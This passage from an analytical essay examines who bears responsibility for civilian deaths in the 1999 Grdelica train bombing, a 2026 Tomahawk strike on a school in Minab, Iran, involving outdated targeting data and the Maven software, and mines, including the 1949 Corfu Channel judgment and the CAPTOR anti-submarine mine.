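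The first bomb had cut the second passenger coach in half, but accounts differ on what the second bomb hit. Clark thought it struck the engine. The World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan outlet that accused NATO of doctoring the video, cited the Frankfurter Rundschau for the claim that the second bomb struck a carriage the first had missed. The committee wrote only that it hit parts of the train.

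Clark's explanation depends on the far end of the bridge being a safe distance from the train. He described the bridge as "a relatively long bridge", but the committee cited an estimate of 50 metres. The train had five carriages, and a passenger coach is usually more than 20 metres long, so the train was probably at least twice as long as the bridge. A 2,000-pound bomb anywhere on the span would have endangered people in the wreck, even if the train had not slid.

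Smoke may explain why the officer did not see where the train had moved, but an attacker who knows there are civilians on a bridge and cannot see them has a reason to wait. Amnesty argued that the crew should have stopped the attack unless destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the likely deaths, and noted that NATO had never claimed this. NATO could have made that claim, since the bridge was still standing and still a lawful target. Without it, the only reason on record for firing again is that the crew had not yet destroyed the bridge.

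The crew had only a few seconds to reconsider the first missile, which excuses that strike but not the second. Firing again required a new decision based on new information, and the crew had time to reconsider while they circled back and while the second missile was in flight. That decision renewed their duties to verify the target and weigh the likely deaths. The mistake about the first missile could even count against them, because they had learned from it exactly what was on the bridge.

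### Why the prosecutor did not investigate

The committee was divided over whether firing the second missile involved "an element of recklessness", but it did not set out the two views. Clark's account gives some support to each, since the pilot tried to aim away from the train but fired at a short bridge that he knew had casualties on it.

All the members nevertheless agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. They cited their criteria for opening a case, which include the chance of proving a crime by "an individual who merits prosecution in the international forum". One member of an aircrew may not have seemed important enough for a court pursuing the organisers of mass killings. The committee explained in its closing recommendations that, for every incident it had reviewed, either the law was unclear or an investigation was unlikely to produce enough evidence against senior figures,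 or against junior ones for "particularly heinous offences". A reckless second shot could be a crime without meeting that test, so the recommendation did not clear the crew of recklessness.

Amnesty objected that the committee had not explained why the evidence would be hard to gather, the World Socialist Web Site reported. According to IWPR, a group that reported on the tribunal, the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, replied that her office had more experienced experts, that Amnesty might not have seen all the information, and that prosecutors need evidence that will stand up in court beyond reasonable doubt. Her last point is correct about indictments, but an investigation comes earlier and is meant to find such evidence. The committee set "credible evidence tending to show" a crime as the minimum for opening an investigation, though it added that a prosecutor may ask for more.

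The committee had also gathered little evidence of its own. It worked entirely from documents, and CBS News noted that it had interviewed no one who directed or carried out the bombing. In February 2000 it sent NATO written questions about specific incidents, and three months later it received a general reply.

The decision is harder to defend given how the committee treated the convoy that NATO bombed two days after the train. It found no criminal recklessness in that case, noting, among other facts, that the attack had stopped as soon as anyone suspected that civilians were present. At Grdelica the crew knew they had hit civilians and attacked again.

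The committee saw no information that would justify investigating anyone higher in the chain of command. But Amnesty thought Clark's account suggested that the pilot had understood his orders to mean he should destroy the bridge regardless of civilian casualties. If so, whoever briefed him would be partly responsible. To find out, an investigator would have had to ask the crew what their orders were.

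## The Minab school, 2026: cruise missiles sent to a target chosen in advance

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Nothing important changed during the missiles' flight, unlike at Grdelica, where the bridge was a lawful target and a train moved onto it while the bomb was in the air. The building in Minab had been a school for years, and the missiles seem to have hit exactly the building American planners had aimed them at.

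### How a Tomahawk reaches its target

A Tomahawk is a small pilotless jet with a warhead of about 450 kg. Ships and submarines launch it, and current versions can fly roughly 1,600 km. People settle the target before launch, in four steps:

1. Targeting staff choose a building and work out its coordinates.
2. Mission planners draw a route that avoids hills and air defences, and save it as a data file.
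3. A headquarters orders a ship or submarine to fire that mission at a set time.
4. The crew loads the file and fires.

A rocket booster pushes the missile out of its tube, the wings unfold, and a jet engine takes over. The missile then flies low at about 880 km/h. It estimates its position by measuring its own acceleration, and corrects the drift in that estimate by using satellite navigation and comparing the height of the ground below with a stored map. Near the target it can also match a camera view of the ground to a stored picture, but only to work out where it is. Nothing on board checks what a building is used for, so a playground painted on the asphalt wouldn't make the missile turn away.

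At that speed, a 400 km flight takes 27 minutes and a 1,600 km flight takes nearly two hours. The US military has not said where the Minab missiles were launched from, so their flight time is unknown.

Operators cannot redirect older Tomahawks after launch, but they can redirect the Block IV version, which entered service in 2004, through a two-way satellite link. They can switch it to one of 15 preprogrammed alternative targets or send it new coordinates. The missile can circle while operators decide what to do, though this uses fuel, and its camera can send back a still picture. Block V, the current version, keeps these functions. With either version, operators can probably intervene until a few minutes before impact.

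It is not publicly known whether the missiles at Minab had these functions. Weapons specialists identified them as "RGM/UGM-109", according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an advocacy site's detailed summary of a United Nations report. That designation covers both old and new versions. The Navy had planned for years to retire the last of the older missiles, so the ones at Minab probably had a satellite link, but someone would still have had to be assigned to use it.

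### The strike and the number of dead

The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, which US forces attacked the same morning. The UN investigators put the strike between 10:30 and 11:30 on a school day and counted seven points of detonation across the school and the base. They reported that a missile struck the lower floor of the school, children moved upstairs, and a second missile struck the upper floor shortly afterwards. Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site News, who interviewed survivors, said in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) that a preschool teacher told her pupils to get under their desks after the first explosion, then led them into the street and told them not to look back.

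Estimates of the death toll differ, and nearly all of them come from Iranian authorities. In March Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died, Reuters reported, while other Iranian officials told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Minab prosecutor gave the most detailed count in early April, listing 156 dead: 120 students, 26 teachers, the unborn child of one of the teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician, according to DeCamp (2026), *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. Bloomberg reports that at least 123 children died. The prosecutor's figure is the most credible total because it is itemised and came after the first confusion, but UN investigators could not check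 it on site because Iran has not let them into the country, their chair said in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026).

### How a school stayed on the target list

Most of what is known about the error comes from unnamed officials. In March, The New York Times described the military's preliminary findings in an article that The Irish Times republished as *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026). *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times in September, drew on people involved in the full Pentagon investigation. These officials may want to shift blame to another office, and the public can't check that from the two accounts. But the accounts agree on the main points, and commercial satellite images confirm what they say about the building.

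Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war, drew up the missiles' target coordinates. They relied on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had labelled the school building a military target. In March, investigators did not yet know whether the agency had newer information. They were also examining the role of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, according to TRT World.

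In the days before the war, the White House wanted an overwhelming first blow, which officials said cut the time for finalising targets. US forces went on to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but they now did much of that work in several minutes with Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines more than 150 sources of data for commanders.

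Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff reviewed the site. The Biden administration had built up that staff after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, and its work included mapping the civilians around a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Officials blamed the missing review partly on the cuts and partly on a decision to keep the team out of planning. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have caught the mistake.

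Senior officers may also have been warned. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources described repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. According to the version in Common Dreams, commanders bypassed these warnings out of "expediency". The warnings seem to have concerned the target list as a whole, and the published accounts don't indicate that anyone named the school.

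According to The Free Press Journal, which summarises the Bloomberg investigation, the New York Times found that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. That would date the images to about 2019, but a commercial image from 2018 already shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Either the planners' images were older than reported, or somebody looked at an image of the school and did not recognise it. Buying newer images would have fixed the first problem but not the second.

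In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database that targeting staff use, and the main entry stayed the same. A fence separating the building from the base had gone up between 2013 and 2016, and new walls and separate entrances appear to have been complete by 2017. The school also had a public website.

At most a couple of hours passed between the decision and the strike at Minab, but the information behind the decision was about nine years out of date. Devitt's excuse, that the attacker acted on the best knowledge available, does not apply because someone in the same government had better knowledge, and anyone with a recent photograph could have had it too.

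### What the targeting software changed

The false label was in the database long before the Maven software became central to American operations, and Maven did not supply it. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, along with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. The officials did not explain how much of that recommendation came from the software's ranking and how much from the people using it.

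The investigators did describe misplaced trust. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale information or contradictions in the intelligence about a target, though the investigators could not establish why. Analysts who think the software has checked the age of the data have less reason to check it themselves, and they may assume it has recently checked a label that nobody has examined since before 2017. People who supervise automated missiles face a similar temptation to trust what the software shows them.

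An officer who spends an hour on a site is more likely to open a recent image than one who spends a minute, though it is impossible to say how much more likely. A slower staff would still have started from the same wrong label and might have made the same mistake. In the run-up to this war, the staff apparently used the hours that Maven saved to get through the target list sooner, not to check it.

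The military had the staff and time to check its targets again. If a fresh look at one fixed site takes an analyst 30 minutes, 1,000 sites take 500 hours, or one working day for 63 people. The 30 minutes is a guess, but the US intelligence agencies could have handled even four times as much work. The attacker also chose the date. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets in an operation launched by choice is different from responding to an attack with no time to plan.

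After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies. So an automatic check was possible, but nobody had made sure one was in place before the software was used to help prepare an air war.

### What the UN mission concluded

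The UN Human Rights Council set up its fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate the repression of protests there. On 17 September 2026, the mission's three independent experts reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. That standard is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

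The mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact" and that neither a stray missile nor damage from the attack on the base explained the deaths, as MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians* reports. It found that anyone could have identified the school and that nothing indicated military use. It also found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, a failure that "went beyond negligence".

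A precise missile strike can be indiscriminate, because the term describes the choice of target rather than the accuracy of the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that indiscriminate attacks include those not directed at a specific military objective. A missile that lands within metres of its aim point still falls under that definition if there is nothing military there.

The finding on state of mind is more contentious. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission held that the United States "acted wilfully" and treated recklessness as enough for that, though lawyers dispute whether recklessness suffices for a war crime. The mission wrote that the US had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). But a state is aware of something only through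 the people who work for it, and the press accounts of the report do not identify anyone who knew of the risk and went ahead.

The mission had no access to American records. It relied on witnesses (73 for the whole report), images, munitions analysis, and media reports about the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry. Its conclusions about what went wrong inside the US military therefore do not independently confirm what officials told reporters. It has much stronger evidence for the physical facts, which are that a Tomahawk hit the school directly and that the building was recognisable as a school.

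A Reuters article in The Straits Times states that the US relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is doubtful, because other accounts of the findings leave it out and it fits badly with the officials' explanation that the building had stayed on an old list. If it is true, the planners had a recent reason to look at the site, which would make their failure to see a school worse.

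### What the US government has accepted

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first said that Iran had hit the school, then that he would accept the results of the inquiry. In June he said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July that it might never be possible to say what happened. Hegseth has said that the United States would never target civilians, which does not answer the charge of recklessness. The White House and the State Department rejected the UN report, according to AP.

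Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missile was American. The preliminary inquiry reached the same conclusion by early March. The full investigation began that month and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. CNN later reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

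By mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had still not published its report, although officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers had told staff that it would not appear before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete.

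By early October, no compensation had been announced and no discipline or charges had been reported. In September Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cited the school and the cuts to civilian protection.

### Who could answer for the strike

The table sets out the case for and against each candidate, assuming that the officials' accounts are broadly right.

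| Candidate | Argument for responsibility | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst of 2019 | Left the note where targeting staff would not see it | Saw what others missed, and may have had no power to change the main database |
| The owners of the database | Their label made the school a target, and it stood uncorrected for years | They may have maintained thousands of entries, and others had a duty to check before an attack |
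| Centcom's targeting staff | Drew up the coordinates without confirming what the building was | Had little time, and trusted a label from the responsible agency |
| Commanders | Set the pace, reportedly bypassed warnings, and left out the civilian-harm team | The warnings may not have mentioned this site |
| The defence secretary | Removed most of the staff whose job was to look for civilians | Their review was optional and might not have caught the error |
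| The launch crew | Fired the missiles | Could not see the target and, as far as is known, had no reason to doubt it |
| Palantir | Supplied the software that staff relied on too much | Did not supply the data or approve the target |
| The United States | Its own forces and agencies made every one of these mistakes | Could argue that its precautions were all that was feasible |

The launch crew has the best defence, even though they took the last step needed for the attack. The duty to cancel an attack depends on being able to tell that something is wrong, and a sailor who sees only a data file has almost no way to tell.

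The analyst is nearly as hard to blame. If they followed the procedure for recording a change, the fault lies with whoever kept two systems that did not share information.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. The first claim is convincing, and two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. The second depends on what counts as a fault, because a program can work as specified while its users believe it does more. The same two people said that such misunderstandings are not unusual. Palantir had staff at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running. If they knew that officers expected Maven to catch stale intelligence and did not correct them, the company would share some moral blame, but no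 published evidence shows that they knew.

Commanders are the most likely to have been reckless, because only they reportedly received a warning and had the power to act on it. They could answer that a general warning about a list didn't tell them that a school was on it. But suppose each target on a list of 1,000 has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being mislabeled. A commander can then be 99.9% sure of any one target, but the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If the warnings should have raised the commander's estimate to 1 in 100, he should expect about ten wrong targets.

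A defence lawyer would object that on this reasoning every large air campaign is reckless, since no list is perfect. The arithmetic is sound, but recklessness also requires that the risk was unreasonable to take, which depends on how easily the commander could have reduced it. Sixty-three people working for a day is little effort. This distinguishes an unavoidable error rate from one that officers had been told about and had time to lower. Lawfare similarly argues that failing to keep lists of protected sites up to date could violate the law of war, and that individuals who were reckless enough could be guilty of a war crime. It also says investigators should consider whether Hegseth's cuts helped to cause the attack.

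Command responsibility probably would not make commanders liable for the Minab strike, even though people made all the decisions. The doctrine requires a crime by subordinates, and the targeting staff may have committed none if they honestly believed that the building was a barracks.

Few courts could decide any of this. The UN mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the International Criminal Court. American military law sets a lower threshold, since a court-martial can punish negligent dereliction of duty, but the military itself would have to bring the charge, and it punished nobody after the Kabul strike of 2021.

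The case against the state is much simpler because it does not depend on finding one culprit. Human Rights Watch argues that the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", even if no one meant to hit a school, and that the United States owes full reparation. The UN mission also called for compensation, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). To contest this, the US government would have to show that checking a fixed building against a recent photograph was not feasible before a war whose date it helped to choose, and it has not tried to do so.

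### Whether a recall would have helped

The Pentagon's investigators found that staff were highly confident the site belonged to the Revolutionary Guards, so even the most advanced Tomahawk would have flown on to the school, as the oldest would.

In the model of the one-hour flight, this corresponds to a near-zero chance that somebody notices the mistake, which makes the recall almost useless.

For a mistake that exists before launch, as at Minab, checking before launch is better in almost every respect than relying on recall, which is meant for facts that change afterwards. Analysts could have looked at a satellite picture the day before, with no fuel running out and no link that might fail. A Block IV missile circling over Minab might also have sent back a picture of a painted playground, and an analyst seeing it for the first time might have stopped the attack.

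The second missile is a harder case than the second strike at Grdelica, where the crew decided to fire again after seeing the first bomb hit the train. Planners had probably prepared both missiles' missions at Minab together, and the gap between the missiles was short. To save the children upstairs, someone would have had to watch the first explosion live, recognise a school, and get new coordinates to the second missile within that gap, and there is no report that anyone was watching.

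The bombers' rule of turning back without confirmation would also have failed if the person confirming had consulted the same database. It would have worked only if confirmation had required a new look at the site. The important step is checking the target against a source other than the one used to list it, and a radio link does not ensure that anyone does this.

### Whether a fixed target keeps responsibility clear

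Defenders of human control often contrast weapons that search for their own targets with ones like the Tomahawk. They argue that if a person picks the building, a person is responsible for the strike. Minab supports part of this argument. The target was chosen before launch, so the choice can't be attributed to the missile, and investigators could use databases, images, messages and computer logs to trace who had handled the target. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* could treat the strike as a direct attack on the school resulting from outdated intelligence, without having to examine how a machine had interpreted its sensor data.

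But a decision can be traced without anyone being clearly to blame for it. Human control over the strike was spread across an old database entry, a set of coordinates and a commander's approval of a long list. The people who chose the target did not know that the building had changed, although someone else did. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which an organisation does something terrible but each member's share looks too small or too innocent to punish. The problem is much older than autonomous weapons, so a responsibility gap can also arise with a weapon that does not select its own target.

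Autonomy still makes a difference. An army can close the gap at Minab by connecting the two databases, requiring a recent image for every fixed target, and making a named officer sign for the check. That officer would then be answerable for a particular building. With a weapon that searches for its own target, the officer can vouch only for a description, an area and a time, because no particular building has been chosen in advance.

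The usual labels for autonomy don't cover this kind of failure because they describe what a weapon does after launch. A Tomahawk with a fixed target therefore counts as firmly under human control, no matter who or what put the target on the list. At Minab, the automation that mattered was in an office, before launch. Amnesty International (2026) and other critics concentrated on the failure to verify the target, while more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth on 12 March to ask whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly because its investigation was still under way.

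## Mines and the Corfu Channel case: harm long after the weapon is laid

Unlike the planners at Minab, who chose the building their missiles hit, a soldier who lays a mine chooses only where to put it. The victim is whoever crosses that ground, perhaps decades after the war has ended. The law still treats the side that laid the mine as its user. In 1949 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, decided a harder case, in which nobody could prove who had laid the mines that killed 44 British sailors.

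### Why the person who lays a mine is still the attacker

A soldier lays a simple anti-personnel mine by burying it just below the surface and arming it. The mine explodes when someone puts enough weight on its pressure plate, which specialists call victim activation. Less than 10 kg is enough for some models, so a small child can set them off. The soldier's last decision is to arm the mine, and the decision-to-effect interval runs from then until someone steps on it.

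Whoever lays a hidden mine remains responsible for the explosion even though someone else's footstep triggers it. A later act by another person can relieve the first person of responsibility if that act is free and informed, but someone who steps on a hidden mine doesn't know she is setting anything off. Someone who climbs a fence past warning signs knows more, which weakens the claim against whoever laid the mine, though not by much if the climber is a farmer with no other land.

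*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, is the main treaty text on using land mines and is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It regulates the laying of mines, so it largely avoids the question of whether the "attack" happens when the soldier lays the mine or when it explodes. It defines indiscriminate use as "any placement" of a mine that is not on or directed against a military objective, or that can be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. It also requires precautions that take account of the effect on local civilians "for the duration of the minefield".

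An officer planning a minefield may have to predict who will walk across it in twenty years, which is harder than predicting who will be at a cruise missile's target in an hour or two. An older legal approach to limiting this problem was to accept mines only for certain purposes. According to *The Law of Land Mine Warfare*, the legal scholar Greenspan accepted mines that protect a defensive position or delay a pursuer, but objected to mines that a raiding party leaves in enemy territory, because the raiders generally cannot ensure that the mines will spare protected people. His reason depends more on whether anyone stays to guard the mines than on whether they are used in attack or defence, since a retreating army also leaves its mines unguarded.

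### The explosions of 22 October 1946

On 22 October 1946 two British cruisers and two destroyers left the port of Corfu and sailed north through the strait between the Greek island and Albania. They used a channel that the Royal Navy had swept for mines in 1944 and checked twice in early 1945. Off the Albanian port of Saranda the destroyer Saumarez struck a mine. The other destroyer, Volage, took her in tow and brought her back to Corfu despite striking a second mine. The Spectator's *Verdict Against Albania* (1949) gives the casualties as 44 killed and 42 injured.

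Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored German-type mines in the same channel, each with about 600 pounds of explosive. Both governments eventually agreed that the mines had been laid recently.

Britain argued mainly that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's consent. Its witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer named Kovacic, testified that he had seen crews load mines onto two ships at the port of Sibenik. The ships left around 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions. In its *Judgment of 9 April 1949*, the International Court of Justice found that this was not enough to prove "a charge of such exceptional gravity against a State". Britain hardly tried to prove that Albania had laid the mines itself, and Albania replied that it had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. The Court concluded that the people who laid the mines "remain unknown".

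### How the Court inferred that Albania knew

As a fallback, Britain argued that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge. The Court did not accept that a state necessarily knows about everything that happens in its waters. But a state's exclusive control of its coast makes it hard for a foreign victim to gather direct proof there. The Court therefore let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

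Some of the evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. In May 1946 one of its coastal batteries had fired at two British cruisers, and Albania then demanded that foreign ships ask permission to pass. An Albanian captain who had been acting coastal commander testified that his lookouts had orders to report every movement in the channel. After the British sweep, Albania protested strongly about the minesweepers, but it never complained that someone had mined its waters and did not open an inquiry, although Greece had done so at once.

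The rest of the evidence concerned what lookouts could see. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers would have needed two to two and a half hours. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts sent a blacked-out motor vessel, 27 metres long and very low in the water, past the lookout post at St George's Monastery. Observers heard its engine at 1,800 metres and first saw it at 570 metres. The experts thought it "indisputable" that coastguards keeping a normal lookout would have noticed the minelaying.

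This test shows that Albania should have known about the minelaying, but not that it did, since a lookout could have missed it. Albania's conduct is further evidence that it knew, because a government surprised by a foreign minefield so close to its shore would have had every reason to complain. But a government that learned the truth late and then protected an ally might also have stayed silent after the sweep, as Albania did. The inference that Albania knew seems strong, but not quite beyond doubt, and the Court was divided. Its own summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), records a vote of 11 to 5 that Albania was responsible.

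### The two hours in which Albania could have warned the ships

Albania's lawyer conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had known about the mines in time to warn shipping. The Court then considered how much time Albania had, on the assumption most favourable to it, that the mines had been laid the night before. A general notice to the shipping of all states might then have been impossible. But the lookouts at St George's Monastery had reported the approaching warships to the coastal commander at about 1 p.m., and Saumarez did not hit a mine until 2:53 or 2:55. The authorities had almost two hours to warn the ships and attempted nothing. The Court held that these "grave omissions" made Albania responsible for both explosions and the resulting deaths.

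Albania was responsible because it knew of the danger and failed to warn the ships. It would have been just as responsible if someone with no connection to Albania had laid the mines.

A warning can also prevent harm when it is too late to recall or disarm a weapon. Nobody could have swept 22 moored mines between one o'clock and three, but the ships could still have turned around. With most weapons, the attacker has to divert the weapon, but anyone who knows where a moored or buried one lies can divert the victims. Many more people can therefore prevent the harm than can disarm the mine, and some of them may have had nothing to do with laying it.

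The Court based the duty to warn on the freedom of shipping, on each state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states, and on "elementary considerations of humanity", which it called even more exacting in peace than in war. It is unclear how far this duty applies in battle, where a state that lays mines wants enemy ships to hit them. The principle fits better after the fighting ends, when an army that withholds its minefield maps is in much the same position as Albania.

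Removing the mines raised a separate legal problem, because people who can disarm a mine may have no right to go where it lies. The Court also found unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel in November without permission, even though that sweep had produced the main evidence.

### What Albania owed, and who did not pay

In a second judgment, *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the Court ordered Albania to pay £843,947. The award had three parts:

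| Loss | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Saumarez, a total loss | £700,087 |
| Damage to Volage | £93,812 |
| Deaths and injuries | £50,048 |

The Court's experts had valued the loss of Saumarez at £716,780, but the Court could not award more than Britain had claimed. The sum for the sailors covered what Britain was spending on pensions, grants, medical treatment and administration, and averaged about £580 for each person killed or injured. Albania denied that the Court could set an amount and stayed away from the hearing. The following March a British minister told Parliament that the government would discuss payment with Albania "at an early date", according to Hansard (1950), the record of parliamentary debates. The two countries did not settle the claim until the 1990s.

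No court tried anyone for the deaths. No one identified the sailors who laid the mines, whoever gave them their orders, or the Albanian officers who could have sent the warning. Only a state could be held responsible, because state responsibility does not require identifying an individual culprit.

### Treaties that limit how long a mine stays dangerous

The oldest rules on this problem are in *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). It forbids three things:

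1. Laying unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them".
2. Laying anchored contact mines that stay live after breaking loose from their moorings.
3. Using torpedoes that stay live after missing their target.

The one-hour limit starts when the crew loses control of its drifting mines, not when it lays them, so a crew that keeps control can leave them live for longer. The Convention is much looser about mines that stay anchored. States must "do their utmost" to make these harmless within a limited time. Once nobody is watching the mines, states must also announce the danger zones, but only as soon as military needs permit. After the war, each state must do its utmost to remove its own mines.

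The Convention applies only if every state in the war has joined it. According to the law article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, no war since 1907 has strictly met this condition, although the Convention has influenced customary law. The Court also could not use it in the Corfu Channel case, because it applies only in wartime.

Amended Protocol II is stricter, but it covers only land, including beaches and river crossings. It makes each party responsible for all the mines it uses and requires it to record their location, number, type, fuse, lifetime and date of laying. When the fighting stops, the party must use these records to protect civilians in areas it controls and hand over the records for mines it left elsewhere, though it may withhold some of them while either side's troops are still on the other's territory. New mines must also be marked with their country of origin and date of production,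 but the records matter more for accountability because the country that made a mine may not be the one that laid it. The Corfu mines were German, but nobody suspected Germany of laying them in 1946.

One state can be responsible for using a mine and another for clearing it. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), assigns the duty to clear mines to the government that controls the territory. The army that laid them must help only to the extent that this government permits. This is practical, because only the government in control can send in deminers, but it can leave a state that was invaded paying to clear the invader's mines. The ICRC's *Addressing landmine pollution* (2025) draws on the "polluter pays" principle of environmental law, which would make the side that laid the mines pay, but applying it requires first establishing which side that was.

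The amended protocol also limits the delay itself. Remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter over an area, need two mechanisms. One makes the mine blow itself up. The other is a back-up that makes it inoperable when a part such as the battery runs out, and states discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva have since taken up the same idea. For 10,000 activated mines the limits work out as follows:

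| Time after landing | Limit | Mines out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | At most 10% have failed to self-destruct | Up to 1,000 |
| 120 days | At most 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine | Up to 10 |

If the full 10% fail to self-destruct, the back-up has to disable 99% of those, since 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001.

The effect of these limits can be estimated in mine-days, where one mine-day is one live mine in the ground for one day, assuming that nobody clears or steps on any mines. Over thirty years, 10,000 ordinary mines that never wear out add up to about 110 million mine-days. If 10,000 mines just meet the limits, then at worst all 10,000 are live for 30 days, 1,000 for the next 90, and 10 for the rest of the thirty years. They add up to about 500,000 mine-days, less than 0.5% of the total for ordinary mines. Most of their danger falls in the first month, when the attacker has the best chance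 of knowing who is in the area.

These limits are requirements for design and manufacture, so a bad batch could exceed them. There is no further deadline for the ten mines that still work. A dead mine still contains explosive, and a farmer who finds one can't tell that it is dead, so people may stay off the land. The limits also apply to hand-laid anti-personnel mines, unless soldiers fence, mark and monitor the area and clear it before they leave. Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruct or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

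### A pressure plate, a soldier with a switch, and CAPTOR

The three weapons below all wait for a target to come to them, but they have very different triggers.

| | Pressure mine | Command-detonated charge | CAPTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Enough weight on the plate | A soldier with a switch | A sound that matches a stored description |
| Interval after the last human decision | Hours to decades | A fraction of a second | Up to weeks or months |
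| What the trigger can tell apart | Heavy from light | Whatever the soldier can see | Submarines from surface ships, and some submarines from others |
| Reach | The spot where it lies | The area the soldier is watching | About 7 km |

A command-detonated charge may stay in place as long as a mine, but somebody has to be watching when it explodes. Amended Protocol II classes it under "other devices" rather than as a mine. People set these devices off by hand or by remote control, or they go off after a set time. The American Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, shows that the difference lies in how the weapon is triggered. A soldier who fires it with a switch chooses whom it hits, but if he attaches a tripwire instead, it becomes a victim-activated mine and he makes his last decision before anyone comes into view.

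CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was an American anti-submarine mine in service from 1979 to 2001. An aircraft, ship or submarine dropped it in deep water, where it anchored itself and listened for submarines. Its container held a homing torpedo, a threat analyser and a library of acoustic signatures, according to Military Periscope, a weapons database. *Encapsulated torpedo mine weapon system* (Sondheimer, 1974), a US Navy patent, describes a weapon of this kind that listens passively, sends out a sonar signal to classify anything it hears, then opens and releases a torpedo that finds the target itself. CAPTOR attacked only submerged targets, according to the VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR mine*, a page by veterans of a patrol squadron.

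By the usual definition, CAPTOR was an autonomous weapon system decades before diplomats began to discuss such systems, because it selected and engaged targets without a further human decision. It was also much more selective than a pressure-plate landmine. But people control both weapons in the same way, by choosing a target description, an area and a period of time. The extra autonomy made CAPTOR's target description much narrower, which should mean fewer mistakes, but it also enlarged the area in which a mistake could happen. Its torpedo, with a reach of about 7 km, threatened any matching submarine within some 170 square kilometres, whereas a landmine threatens whoever steps on it.

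A submarine's sound can also match an entry in the sound library when the submarine is the wrong target. India and Libya sailed Soviet-designed submarines during the Cold War, so a match might identify the class but not the country operating it. A submarine also sounds the same after a ceasefire, so a match can't show whether the fighting has stopped.

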